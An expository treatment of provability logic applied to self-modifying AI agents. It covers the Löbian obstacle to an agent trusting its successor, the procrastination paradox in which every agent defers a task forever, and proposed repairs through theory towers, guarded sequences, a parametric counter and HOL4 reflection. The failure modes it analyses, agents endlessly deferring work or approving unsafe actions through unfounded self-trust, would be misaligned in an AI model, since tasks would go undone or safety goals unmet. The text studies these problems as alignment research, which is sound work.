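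The best-known logic with many boxes is GLP, which Giorgi Japaridze introduced in 1986. It has a box [n] for every natural number n. As *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) explains the usual reading, [n]A means that A follows from the base theory together with all true Πₙ sentences. A Π₁ sentence asserts that every number passes some mechanical check, as Goldbach's conjecture does, and higher n allow more alternations of "for every" and "there is". Each box obeys the laws of GL, and two principles connect them, where ⟨k⟩A abbreviates ¬[k]¬A:

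- [m]A → [n]A, when m ≤ n
- ⟨k⟩A → [n]⟨k⟩A, when k < n

The first means that a higher box proves everything a lower one does. The second comes from the extra axioms. If PA is consistent, then "no number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA" is a true Π₁ sentence. It is therefore one of the axioms behind [1], so [1] proves that PA is consistent.

GLP is harder to calculate with than GL, and no class of models of the kind described above matches it exactly. Lev Beklemishev found an efficient translation of GLP into a weaker logic that does have such models. *Satisfiability problems on sums of Kripke frames* (2020) uses this translation to show that GLP, like GL, is decidable in polynomial memory. But leaving out the letters doesn't make the problem easy, as it does for GL. Pakhomov proved that letterless GLP is PSPACE-complete, but can be decided in polynomial time if the number of different boxes is fixed.

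An agent also couldn't search for proofs in the theories that the higher boxes stand for, because those theories use the true Π₁ sentences as axioms, and no program can list these sentences. For two agents that both run proof searches, the appropriate tools are the logics with □ and △, or GL itself if their theories differ only by consistency axioms.

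## Testing whether an agent can trust its successor

An agent that can write programs can also write its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 MIRI draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent acts only when it has a proof that the action meets its goal, and it can build another agent that follows the same rule. They asked whether the first agent can prove that building the second is acceptable. If it can, the second should be able to approve a third in the same way, and so on. They call such agents tiling agents. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the name reflects the idea that the agent's properties should repeat over time as tiles repeat across a plane.

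When both agents use the same theory, the proof fails at one step, a failure called the Löbian obstacle. Letting the agent trust its own proofs removes this obstacle but causes a different failure, in which every agent leaves the task to its successor.

### What the parent has to prove

The two agents are the parent and the successor. Both have the goal G and use a theory T, such as PA, with □ meaning provability in T. In the 2013 draft, an action is also acceptable if nothing important changes, so that an agent without a proof is allowed to do nothing. G here includes that outcome.

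An agent takes an action only if it has found a T-proof that the action leads to G, so the parent needs a T-proof of "build → G" to build the successor. Suppose the successor has n possible actions, including doing nothing, and let bᵢ be the sentence "the parent builds the successor, and the successor takes action i". The natural argument for "build → G" has five lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
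|---|---|---|
| 1 | build → (b₁ or b₂ or … or bₙ) | the successor always takes one of its actions |
| 2 | bᵢ → □(bᵢ → G) | the successor's program acts only on a T-proof |
| 3 | □(bᵢ → G) → (bᵢ → G) | what T proves is true |
| 4 | bᵢ → G | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | build → G | line 1, and line 4 for every i |

The parent can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading the successor's program. (Doing nothing needs no proof, but it meets G by definition, so line 4 holds for it directly.) Line 3 is an instance of T's reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 only if it proves bᵢ → G, which is line 4. The parent must therefore prove line 4 in some other way for every action the successor might take, so the successor's checks on its own actions save the parent no work.

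For example, suppose the agents control the valve that fills a water tank, and G is the statement that the tank doesn't overflow. The parent has proved that a quarter-open valve is safe. It considers building a faster successor that could work out whether a half-open valve is safe. The parent can prove that the successor will open the valve halfway only after proving that this is safe. But the parent can't conclude that the tank won't overflow if the successor does so, unless it does the calculation itself.

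Now suppose that a fully open valve would flood the tank, and that T proves this. Take it as given that the successor exists, and let h be "the successor opens the valve fully". Since T proves h → ¬G, the sentence h → G is equivalent to ¬h. If we idealise the successor as searching through every possible proof, it opens the valve fully exactly when T proves h → G. This gives the equation

h ↔ □¬h.

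This is the equation for a sentence that asserts its own refutability, and its solution is □⊥. The successor floods the tank if and only if T is inconsistent. A person who believes that T is consistent can conclude that the tank is safe. But the parent would have to prove ¬h, which is equivalent to T's consistency, and T can't prove that.

### The same obstacle with expected utility

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that the trouble also arises for an agent that compares expected utilities (average values weighted by probability) instead of demanding certainty about an all-or-nothing goal.

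Their agent has a fallback, a default action for each observation it might make. A second component, the suggester, may propose a different action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback. Programmers who believe T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback in expectation, even if they don't trust the suggester.

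Suppose the agent considers building a successor of the same design. The successor will see one of two signals, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and its fallback is worth 0.5 after the first signal and 0.7 after the second. On average the successor's fallback is worth

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58.

The parent has shown only what the successor's fallback is worth. That value makes building the successor look like an improvement if the parent's own fallback is worth 0.55, but the successor may take a different action. It will do so only if it has a T-proof that the other action is at least as good, so the parent needs to know that such proofs have true conclusions. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for every signal and action only if it also proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the fallback would then have to be the worst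 policy available.

The agent therefore can't repeat the argument that convinced its programmers. In this model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent has the same difficulty trusting the version of itself that will run tomorrow.

The argument's other assumptions are about the environment and are easier to meet. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that they can hold in causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, if the graph has a particular structure.

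### Why the parent cannot check every action in advance

With three valve settings, the parent could examine each one itself. It could also simulate a successor whose proof search has a fixed limit and see what the successor does. Either method would establish line 4 without reflection.

Neither method suits a successor worth building. A successor that issues twenty commands, each chosen from ten options, has 10²⁰ possible courses of action, which is too many to check one by one. Simulating the successor takes at least as much computation as running it. If the parent could predict exactly what the successor would do, it would have little reason to build it, except to work faster or do more at once.

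*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) uses its title term for an agent's reliable reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The underlying principle, as MIRI summarises it, is that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. For example, as a chess program improves, an observer becomes more confident that it will win but less able to predict its next move. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* applies this to a chess player that models itself. The player spends another minute thinking because it expects the extra thought to be aimed at winning, although it can't predict what the thoughts will be.

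Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into a formal requirement that the successor's observations, internal states and actions appear in the parent's proof only inside quantifiers. The parent may prove "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then G", but its proof may not depend on knowing that the successor will take a particular action, such as b₇. Lines 2 to 4 of the argument have this general form, so line 3 is hard to avoid.

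This requirement also explains why MIRI studied theorem provers in its research on advanced AI, even though it thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The usual framework of expected-utility maximisation didn't satisfy the Vingean principle, and proofs were the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor in the abstract.

### Checking finished proofs one at a time

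The parent has a much easier task if it stays in place and checks each proof that the successor produces. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. The machine may act once it has verified a sentence A. If it learns only that the assistant has proved A, it can conclude □A but can't infer A from it. If it obtains the proof and checks it line by line, it has verified A and may act.

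The formula Prf from the first section makes the difference precise. For every sentence A and every particular number n, T proves

Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) → A.

For each number n, T proves the implication "if Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) then A". If n codes a proof of A, T proves A and therefore the implication. If it doesn't, T proves that by calculation, and the implication holds because its condition is false. But the general statement "for every x, if Prf(x, ⌜A⌝) then A" is equivalent to □A → A, which by Löb's theorem T proves only if it proves A. A parent that wants to approve the successor in advance needs this general statement, while a checker needs only the case for the proof in front of it.

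The parent still has to check each proof, so the successor can act no faster than the parent can check, although checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one. Weaver also considers a statement A whose proof is too long for any machine to write out, even though a short argument shows that the proof exists. The machine can then prove that A is provable, but it can't act on that result.

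Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* suggests using this kind of check for self-modifying programs by requiring a proof with every modification. Löb's theorem doesn't stop a fixed checker from verifying these proofs. But if a modification replaces the checker, the old checker has to verify a general claim about everything the new one will accept, which raises the parent's problem again.

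Weaver instead considers changing what counts as permission to act, so that a machine accepts □A as permission for whatever A permits. This handles the cases of the assistant and the overlong proof, but it leaves gaps. The machine may prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable without being able to prove "A(n) for every n". It may also prove "A or □A" without proving either half. Both results should permit the action, but neither does under the new rule.

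It is tempting to close all such gaps at once with a self-referential rule. Call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Writing C for "this action is acceptable", we get

C ↔ (safe or □C).

It follows that □C → C, and by Löb's theorem T proves C. This works for any action, so the agent is permitted to flood the tank. The 2013 draft considered and rejected this rule. The rule was meant to let the agent trust longer chains of its own proofs, but it removed the safety condition altogether.

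### The procrastination paradox

The next example shows the effect of too much trust over time. An agent wants a button pressed, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, the same program faces the same choice the next day. On day t, the agent waits if it finds a T-proof that someone will press the button on a later day. Otherwise, it presses the button.

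Let Wₜ be the statement "someone presses the button after day t". Suppose T had the reflection principle for its own proofs. We could then argue in T about the agent on day t + 1 as follows.

1. If that agent presses the button, Wₜ is true.
2. If that agent waits, it has found a proof of Wₜ₊₁, so □Wₜ₊₁ holds.
3. By reflection, Wₜ₊₁ is true. Any day after day t + 1 is also after day t, so Wₜ is true.

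The agent on day t + 1 either presses or waits, so T proves Wₜ, and the agent on day t is allowed to wait. The same argument applies every day. Every agent waits, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

A theory with full reflection for itself is inconsistent, so bad decisions based on it are unsurprising. But the paradox also arises when the agent on each day has its own theory (T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on), and each theory has the reflection principle for the next one but not for itself. The three steps still work if step 2 refers to provability in Tₜ₊₁. Each Tₜ proves Wₜ, so every agent waits and every Wₜ is false. The theories are therefore unsound, even though they may all be consistent.

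In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but also contains extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, "someone presses the button on some day" can be true because the day is one of the extra elements, which no sequence of actual days reaches.

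Step 3 in the button argument is the same inference as line 3 in the parent's argument. If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then step 3 is unavailable and the argument for waiting fails. The agent has no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. They conclude that a satisfactory design must let an agent approve obviously safe successors without letting it put off a task forever.

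### Goals that a false proof can hide behind

The button goal, "Someone presses the button on a later day", can be false without any single day showing that it is false, so a consistent theory can prove it even when it is false. By contrast, if the environment is computable and "The tank never overflows" is false, a finite calculation shows that it is false, as with Goldbach's conjecture. A theory containing PA that proved this false statement would therefore be inconsistent.

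For goals of the form "at every time, no harm has occurred", the parent therefore needs less than full reflection. If it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent, it can infer that any goal of this form the successor proves is true. This doesn't help if both agents use T, because T can't prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so an endless line of successors is possible in principle for goals of this form.

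### Does the problem depend on formal proofs?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that both difficulties are likely to matter in some form for future AI systems, even ones that don't use formal logic. Their main evidence is that the reasoning about the button requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning, and doesn't refer to how the agent works. They also report that two attempts to get round the Löbian obstacle ran into versions of the paradox, including a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities.

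That is good evidence that the paradox isn't limited to proofs. But the button argument only works if the agent is indifferent to delay and there is no last day. If pressing the button tomorrow is worth slightly less than pressing it today, the agent has a reason to press it now. Many practical tasks have deadlines or are worth less if delayed, so the paradox doesn't apply to them in this form.

The Löbian obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for standard logics of knowledge and belief. In a standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows every theorem, knows the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows them. Logics of belief make the same assumptions about belief. These are the derivability conditions with "knows" or "believes" in place of "proves", so Löb's theorem follows if the logic also allows self-referential sentences.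 The usual axiom for knowledge, □A → A, then makes every sentence a theorem, as it would in GL. Logics of belief often assume only that an agent doesn't believe a contradiction, but even this weaker assumption makes them inconsistent. Economists and computer scientists can use these logics to model agents without inconsistency because they usually leave out self-referential sentences.

The claim is weaker for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they prove that certain expected-utility agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents don't face the Löbian obstacle, so the obstacle in its exact form depends on how an agent reasons. But the proof needs strong assumptions about self-trust. In their most developed result, an agent that doesn't yet know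 which action it will choose must estimate that action's value as well as if it did know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. This assumption takes the place of the missing step in the parent's argument, and it remains to be shown that a realistic agent could satisfy it.

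Fallenstein and Soares have better support for their claims about the paradox than for their claims about the obstacle, because the paradox has already appeared in a system that doesn't use proofs. Löb's theorem blocks only agents whose reasoning obeys something like the derivability conditions.

### A checklist for a proposed design

The derivations above suggest four questions to ask about any design in which agents approve successors on the strength of proofs.

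1. *What theory does the parent use?* List its axioms, including any about provability. If it has the reflection principle for its own proofs, it is inconsistent and will approve anything.

2. *What theory does the successor use?* The parent's theory must prove that the successor's proofs are correct, at least for the statements on which the successor will act. It can't do this in general if the two theories are the same. A stronger theory for the successor doesn't help. If the parent can prove that the successor's theory contains its own, then trusting the successor's proofs would mean trusting its own. A weaker theory for the successor can remove the obstacle, though each generation then has less to work with.

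3. *What kind of statement is the goal?* If the goal is that something never happens, a failure occurs at a definite time, and the parent may need only the consistency of the successor's theory. The same is true of a task with a deadline. If the goal is that something happens at some time, with no deadline and no cost of delay, look for the button argument.

4. *May the line of successors be infinite?* If it may, and each theory proves full reflection for the next, the theories are unsound and an "at some time" goal may never be met. If the line is finite, work out how many successors the design allows, and check that the last agent can do the task without handing it on.

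## Giving successors weaker or parameterised theories

The parent's argument for building a successor fails at line 3, where the parent's theory has to prove that the successor's proofs are correct. Löb's theorem blocks this step when both agents use the same theory, but a stronger theory can prove that a weaker theory's proofs are correct. The earliest repairs therefore keep ordinary provability and change which theory each agent uses.

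### A tower of theories

Let T₀ be PA. T₁ adds to T₀, for every formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number x, if T₀ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". T₂ adds the same axioms about proofs in T₁, and T₃ adds them about proofs in T₂. Each step adds much more than consistency, since reflection for PA is already stronger than every PA+n.

Suppose an agent that uses T₃ considers building a successor that uses T₂. Line 3 is now "if T₂ proves bᵢ → G, then bᵢ → G", which is an axiom of T₃, so the parent can finish the argument. The parent doesn't have to reason separately about the successor's own successors, because building another agent is one of the actions bᵢ. The sequence of successors then continues as follows.

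1. The T₃ agent approves a T₂ agent.
2. The T₂ agent approves a T₁ agent.
3. The T₁ agent approves a T₀ agent.

The T₀ agent can still open and close valves based on its own proofs. But to approve another PA agent, it would need the reflection principle for PA, which PA can't prove. Starting three levels up therefore allows three handovers. Fallenstein and Soares put ZFC at the bottom, start at T₇ and get seven rewrites. To show that their tower is consistent, they assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the usual operations of set theory can't reach from below. In their model, leaving the code alone counts as a rewrite, so even an agent that doesn't want to change has to move down a level at every step.

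Starting at an infinite level only delays the problem. The theory T_ω contains the axioms of every Tₙ and proves each Tₙ sound, so an agent using it could choose a successor at level one million. But the agent has to choose some finite level, and each later successor must have a lower level than the last, until none remain. The levels also run out from any higher starting point, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that continue counting past the finite ones) ends.

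Each successor also can't prove some theorems that its parent could. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem from the first section is provable in T₁ but not in PA, so the last agent in the line can't rely on it, though its parent could.

The procrastination paradox causes only a short delay here. If the button agents use T₃ on day 0, T₂ on day 1, T₁ on day 2, and T₀ from day 3 onwards, the first three agents wait because each trusts the next. To wait, the agent on day 3 would need a T₀-proof that someone presses the button later. A later agent presses only if T₀ fails to prove some statement, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so such a proof would also establish T₀'s consistency. T₀ has no such proof, so the agent on day 3 presses the button.

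Fallenstein and Soares don't find the tower satisfactory, though they think it may lead to something better. They also apply it to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. Such a machine could rewrite itself into versions with weaker theories, which they call undesirable, and weaker theories don't solve a second problem. To prove that a rewrite is better, the machine needs an upper limit on how well it would do by staying as it is. But it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent verifier might accept anything, including, by luck, the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is better than staying as it is.

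### When consistency is enough

For a goal such as "the tank never overflows", the parent only has to prove that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the successor took action b because its theory proved b → G, but b → G was false. The tank would then overflow at some definite time, and the theory could prove this by calculation, which would make it inconsistent. The argument works for any statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" (a Π₁ sentence, as in the description of GLP). Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives "do not destroy the world" as an example, provided that a bounded calculation can settle whether the world still exists at time t.

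Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is not enough to trust its proof that "someone presses the button on some day". Suppose the button is connected to a program that presses it only on finding a PA proof of 0 = 1, and the successor uses PA + ¬Con(PA). This theory implies that such a proof exists, so it wrongly predicts a press. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove both that the successor's theory is consistent and that no press will ever come.

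Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted utility fits the favourable case. Let the weights on successive time steps be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let the utility at each step lie between 0 and 1. The claim "this action is worth at least as much as the fallback" compares two infinite sums, which no finite calculation can evaluate in general. But after five steps, the remaining weights add up to only 1/32, or 0.03125. If the action is worth 0.5 and the fallback 0.6, the first five terms show that the action is worth at most 0.53125 and the fallback at least 0.56875, so the claim is false. In general, one can restate the claim as "for every pair of cut-off times, the action's partial sum plus the largest possible remainder is at least the fallback's partial sum". If the weights and utilities are computable rational numbers, this restatement has the required form.

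### A tower with no bottom

If consistency is all that the parent needs, the line of successors can be endless. Fallenstein's note, which reports work with Paul Christiano, defines theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on by

Sₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Sₙ₊₁)),

where ψ(n) means "n is not the number of a ZFC proof of a contradiction". The definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that definitions of this kind pick out exactly one sequence.

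In the axiom, Con(Sₙ₊₁) is conditional on ψ(n), which means that n doesn't code a ZFC proof of a contradiction. PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n, so Sₙ proves Con(Sₙ₊₁). PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would be a proof that ZFC is consistent.

We can see why the theories are consistent by first supposing that ZFC is inconsistent and that its first contradiction has number 3. The axiom of S₃ then adds nothing, so S₃ amounts to PA. S₂ is PA+1, S₁ is PA+2 and S₀ is PA+3, which again gives a finite tower, this time of consistency statements. Wherever the first contradiction came, S₀ would be one of the theories PA+n, all of which ZFC proves consistent. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, S₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if S₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". If S₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own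 consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Hence if ZFC is consistent, so is S₀. The other theories are then consistent too, because if Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ would prove both that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Every added axiom is therefore true, so the theories are sound.

Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives the answer that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found. The incompleteness theorems don't rule out such a sequence, and a program can list one in which every theory is sound. But there is no listable sequence of consistent theories for which *PA proves*, in one general statement, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

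Löb's theorem gives a short proof of the second half. Suppose PA proves the general statement, and let χ be "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent". If PA proves χ, then each theory, since it contains PA, proves the next one inconsistent. Each theory also proves the next one consistent, so each is inconsistent, and χ is true. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA ⊢ □χ → χ. By Löb's theorem PA proves χ, and since PA is sound, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

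Fallenstein's sequence avoids this result because of the guard. Each step has its own proof, which includes a check of one more number, and no single proof in PA covers all the steps. Similarly, each agent in the line can approve the next, but the argument that this continues forever depends on the consistency of ZFC, which none of the agents can prove.

Less strength is lost than in the finite tower. Sₙ proves everything that Sₙ₊₁ proves, plus Con(Sₙ₊₁), so each successor loses at least one theorem. But logicians also measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly records how far past the finite numbers the theory can justify induction. These ordinals never rise along the sequence and can't fall forever, so they eventually stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal PA's from the start, but hadn't had time to check.

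S₁ is weaker than S₀, but that alone is no reason to reject it, because every sound theory T is weaker than T + Con(T). An agent using S₀ can also approve a successor that uses S₁, but not one that uses S₀. A more serious objection is that the axioms are odd. Łełyk and Walsh observe that such sequences generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may not be possible to define one from natural theories alone.

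The procrastination paradox doesn't arise because the theories are sound, so they can't all prove that a later agent will press the button while every agent waits. The restriction that prevents the paradox also limits what these agents can delegate. Trusting the next theory's consistency lets an agent delegate goals of the form "X never happens", but the agent will usually have to do a task with no deadline itself.

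### Asking for more trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains an earlier endless sequence of theories, V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on, with more ambitious axioms. The guard is nearly the same, with ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) in place of ZFC, but in Vₙ it applies to the full reflection principle for Vₙ₊₁. The theories are consistent if ZF is, by an argument like the one above. Łełyk and Walsh use the same guard in their proof of a similar theorem by Albert Visser.

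These theories are unsound, because every Vₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. To show this, let Vₙ⁺ be Vₙ plus the axiom that ZF is consistent. If Vₙ₊₁⁺ were inconsistent, Vₙ₊₁ would prove that ZF is inconsistent. Since Vₙ⁺ trusts Vₙ₊₁, it could then conclude that ZF is inconsistent, which contradicts its new axiom. Vₙ⁺ therefore proves that Vₙ₊₁⁺ is consistent. The new axiom satisfies every guard, so PA can prove this for all n in a single proof. By the result above, every Vₙ⁺ is inconsistent, which means that every Vₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

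An agent using V₀ would thus expect a search for a contradiction in ZF to succeed. The construction is also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, since every agent trusts its successor to get the button pressed, and so waits. The draft offered the construction as a technical demonstration that trust can continue through any number of successors, not as a set of beliefs for a real agent.

A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "some number passes this check". This is stronger than consistency but weaker than full soundness. Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each proving the next one 1-consistent. If every agent stops searching for proofs after a known time, "someone presses the button on some day" is a statement of the form above. An agent using one of these theories could then trust a proof of that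 statement by a successor using the next theory. Since the successor's theory is 1-consistent, someone would eventually press the button, but there is no limit on how late that would be.

The next level is 2-consistency. A 2-consistent theory also proves no false statement of the form "from some day on, the tank never overflows". Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists. If D is true, the sequence still descends after its first theory is removed, and this fact has the form "for every n, there is a proof". A 2-consistent theory is compatible with all true statements of that form, so the first theory is compatible with this one. The first theory also proves that the second is 2-consistent, so it is compatible with D. This reasoning can be carried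 out in arithmetic with D as an axiom, so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory is therefore inconsistent, so D is false.

That rules out an endless line of agents whose theories a program can list, if each theory is sound about such goals and proves that the next one is too. A designer would have to accept a finite line or find another kind of argument.

### One theory with an unknown counter

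The 2013 draft's other repair, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a constant κ to the language of arithmetic. κ stands for some ordinary number, but the axioms don't say which. The theory, T_κ, has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ′)

for every formula φ, where □ means provability in T_κ itself and φ′ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if κ is positive and T_κ proves something about κ, the same thing holds of κ − 1.

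Löb's theorem doesn't make T_κ inconsistent, because T_κ doesn't have the plain reflection principle. Taking φ to be ⊥ gives κ > 0 → ¬□⊥, which means that if κ is positive, T_κ is consistent. T_κ therefore can't prove κ > 0. Someone outside the theory can check by induction that all its axioms are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If they hold when κ is n, then all theorems of T_κ are true for κ = n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1.

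To use T_κ, the agents need goals that mention κ. An agent at time t takes an action only if T_κ proves that the tank will then stay safe up to time t + κ. The parent considers building a successor that will act at time t + 1 under the same rule.

- If κ = 0, the parent only has to show that the tank is safe up to time t, which it can check directly.
- If κ > 0, the successor acts only if T_κ proves that the tank stays safe up to (t + 1) + κ. The axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, so the tank stays safe up to (t + 1) + (κ − 1), which is t + κ.

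The parent has now proved what its own rule requires, without weakening the theory or knowing which action the successor will take. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way. Each handover reduces the guarantee by one unit, but the extra time step restores it. Since the proofs hold for every value of κ, an outside observer can conclude that the tank is safe at all times.

The agent can't draw that conclusion, because its axioms treat κ as one particular number. It can prove safety up to t + κ, but it can't replace κ with "every number". Its trust in its successor is also conditional on κ > 0, which it can't prove. κ plays the same role as the level in the finite tower, except that the agent doesn't know its level and so never finds itself at the bottom. It is unclear what a rational agent would mean by believing a statement about κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff again claimed a technical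 success, not a realistic design.

T_κ also avoids the button problem. If every agent waited because T_κ proved that someone would press later, T_κ would have proved a false statement that doesn't mention κ. This can't happen, because T_κ proves no false statements about ordinary numbers. The argument for waiting fails at κ = 0, where the parent has no reason to trust its successor. Changing the goal to "someone presses by time t + κ" doesn't justify waiting either, because a proof that the goal will be met would have to be correct for κ = 0, when the deadline is now.

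### Reflection in a theorem prover

These repairs were arguments on paper until *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a program that builds and checks formal proofs. HOL is higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individual objects. The implementation involves two copies of HOL. Outer HOL is the logic HOL4 works in, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic inside outer HOL, with formulas and proofs as data.

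Kumar and collaborators had already defined inner HOL's proofs and models, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, and had proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Reflection also requires showing that a formula means the same thing inside the model as outside, because a model interprets the formulas as statements about certain sets.

Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that proves this for one formula at a time. For example, it translates the expression Suc x, "the number after x", into inner HOL. A function called to_inner assigns every number a set to represent it in the model, and HOL4 proves that the inner expression denotes the set that represents Suc x. For longer expressions, the program starts with the smallest parts and combines the results. It also repeats the user's definitions inside the model, so that defined terms keep their meaning. The reflection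 principle then follows. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model. Because φ means the same outside the model, it also holds in outer HOL.

Gödel's second theorem implies that HOL can't do this without a further assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that HOL has a type large enough to hold the model, and they worked to give this assumption the same content as the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which set theorists have long studied. Outer HOL uses the large cardinal to trust inner HOL, which is one handover in the tower. Inner HOL can't use that cardinal again to trust a further copy, because the model can't contain a copy of the type that holds it.

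To get further, they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and implement a technique called model polymorphism, which lets a proof use reflection repeatedly. The technique is meant to verify that a system that can replace itself, including the part that does the replacing, always keeps some safety property. With plain reflection, the guarantee would stop after the first replacement. The button argument doesn't apply here because it needs a task that someone can put off, whereas the safety property has to hold at all times.

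## Changing the logic or the kind of proof

The towers, the guarded sequences and the theory with κ all keep Löb's theorem and work around it through their axioms. A more direct repair is to deny one of the theorem's assumptions, which are the three derivability conditions and the existence of the self-referential sentence Ψ. If we first read □ as belief instead of provability, we can more easily judge what an agent would lose with each denial.

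### Reasoners and their beliefs

The logician Raymond Smullyan worked out this reading in a 1986 paper, "Logicians Who Reason About Themselves", and in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided* (1987). He writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p, or will believe it", and sorts reasoners into types, each with all the abilities of the one before.

| Type | What the reasoner can do | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
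| 1 | believes every tautology, and believes q if he believes p and p → q | propositional logic |
| 2 | believes B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | D2 |
| 3 | believes Bp whenever he believes p | D1 |
| 4 | believes Bp → BBp | D3 |

The list stops at type 4 because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that he is of type 4, so a fifth type defined by that knowledge would add nothing.

Smullyan replaces the diagonal lemma with an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Let k be "this native is a knight". If the native asserts q, a visitor who believes the rules of the island will believe k ↔ q. Since q can be about the visitor's beliefs, the native can create a self-referential sentence by making a statement. For example, "You will never believe that I am a knight" gives k ↔ ¬Bk, which is Gödel's equation.

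### A belief that comes true by being held

A reasoner of type 4 is considering the island's mineral baths for his rheumatism. His doctor says that the cure is largely psychological, and that if he believes it will work, it will. The reasoner trusts his doctor, so he believes BC → C, where C is "the cure will work". But he has no evidence for C, and no reason to expect that he will come to believe it. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner now believes k ↔ (Bk → C), where k is "the native is a knight", and he can argue as follows.

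1. If he comes to believe k, he will believe what the native said, which is Bk → C. He will also believe Bk, because he is aware of his own beliefs. He will therefore believe C.
2. According to the doctor, C will then be true. So if he comes to believe k, the cure will work.
3. That is exactly what the native said, so the native is a knight.
4. He now believes that the native is a knight, so by step 2 the cure will work.

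The reasoner believes C, so if the doctor was right, the cure works. The native doesn't have to be honest or know any medicine, since the argument depends only on the reasoner's belief in the island's rules. This argument is the proof of Löb's theorem with k in place of Ψ.

This belief is harmless because holding it makes it true. But the four steps also work if BC → C comes from the reasoner's confidence in himself. Let C be "the half-open valve is safe", and suppose he believes that he is never wrong about valves. He will conclude that the valve is safe, even though his belief has no effect on whether it is.

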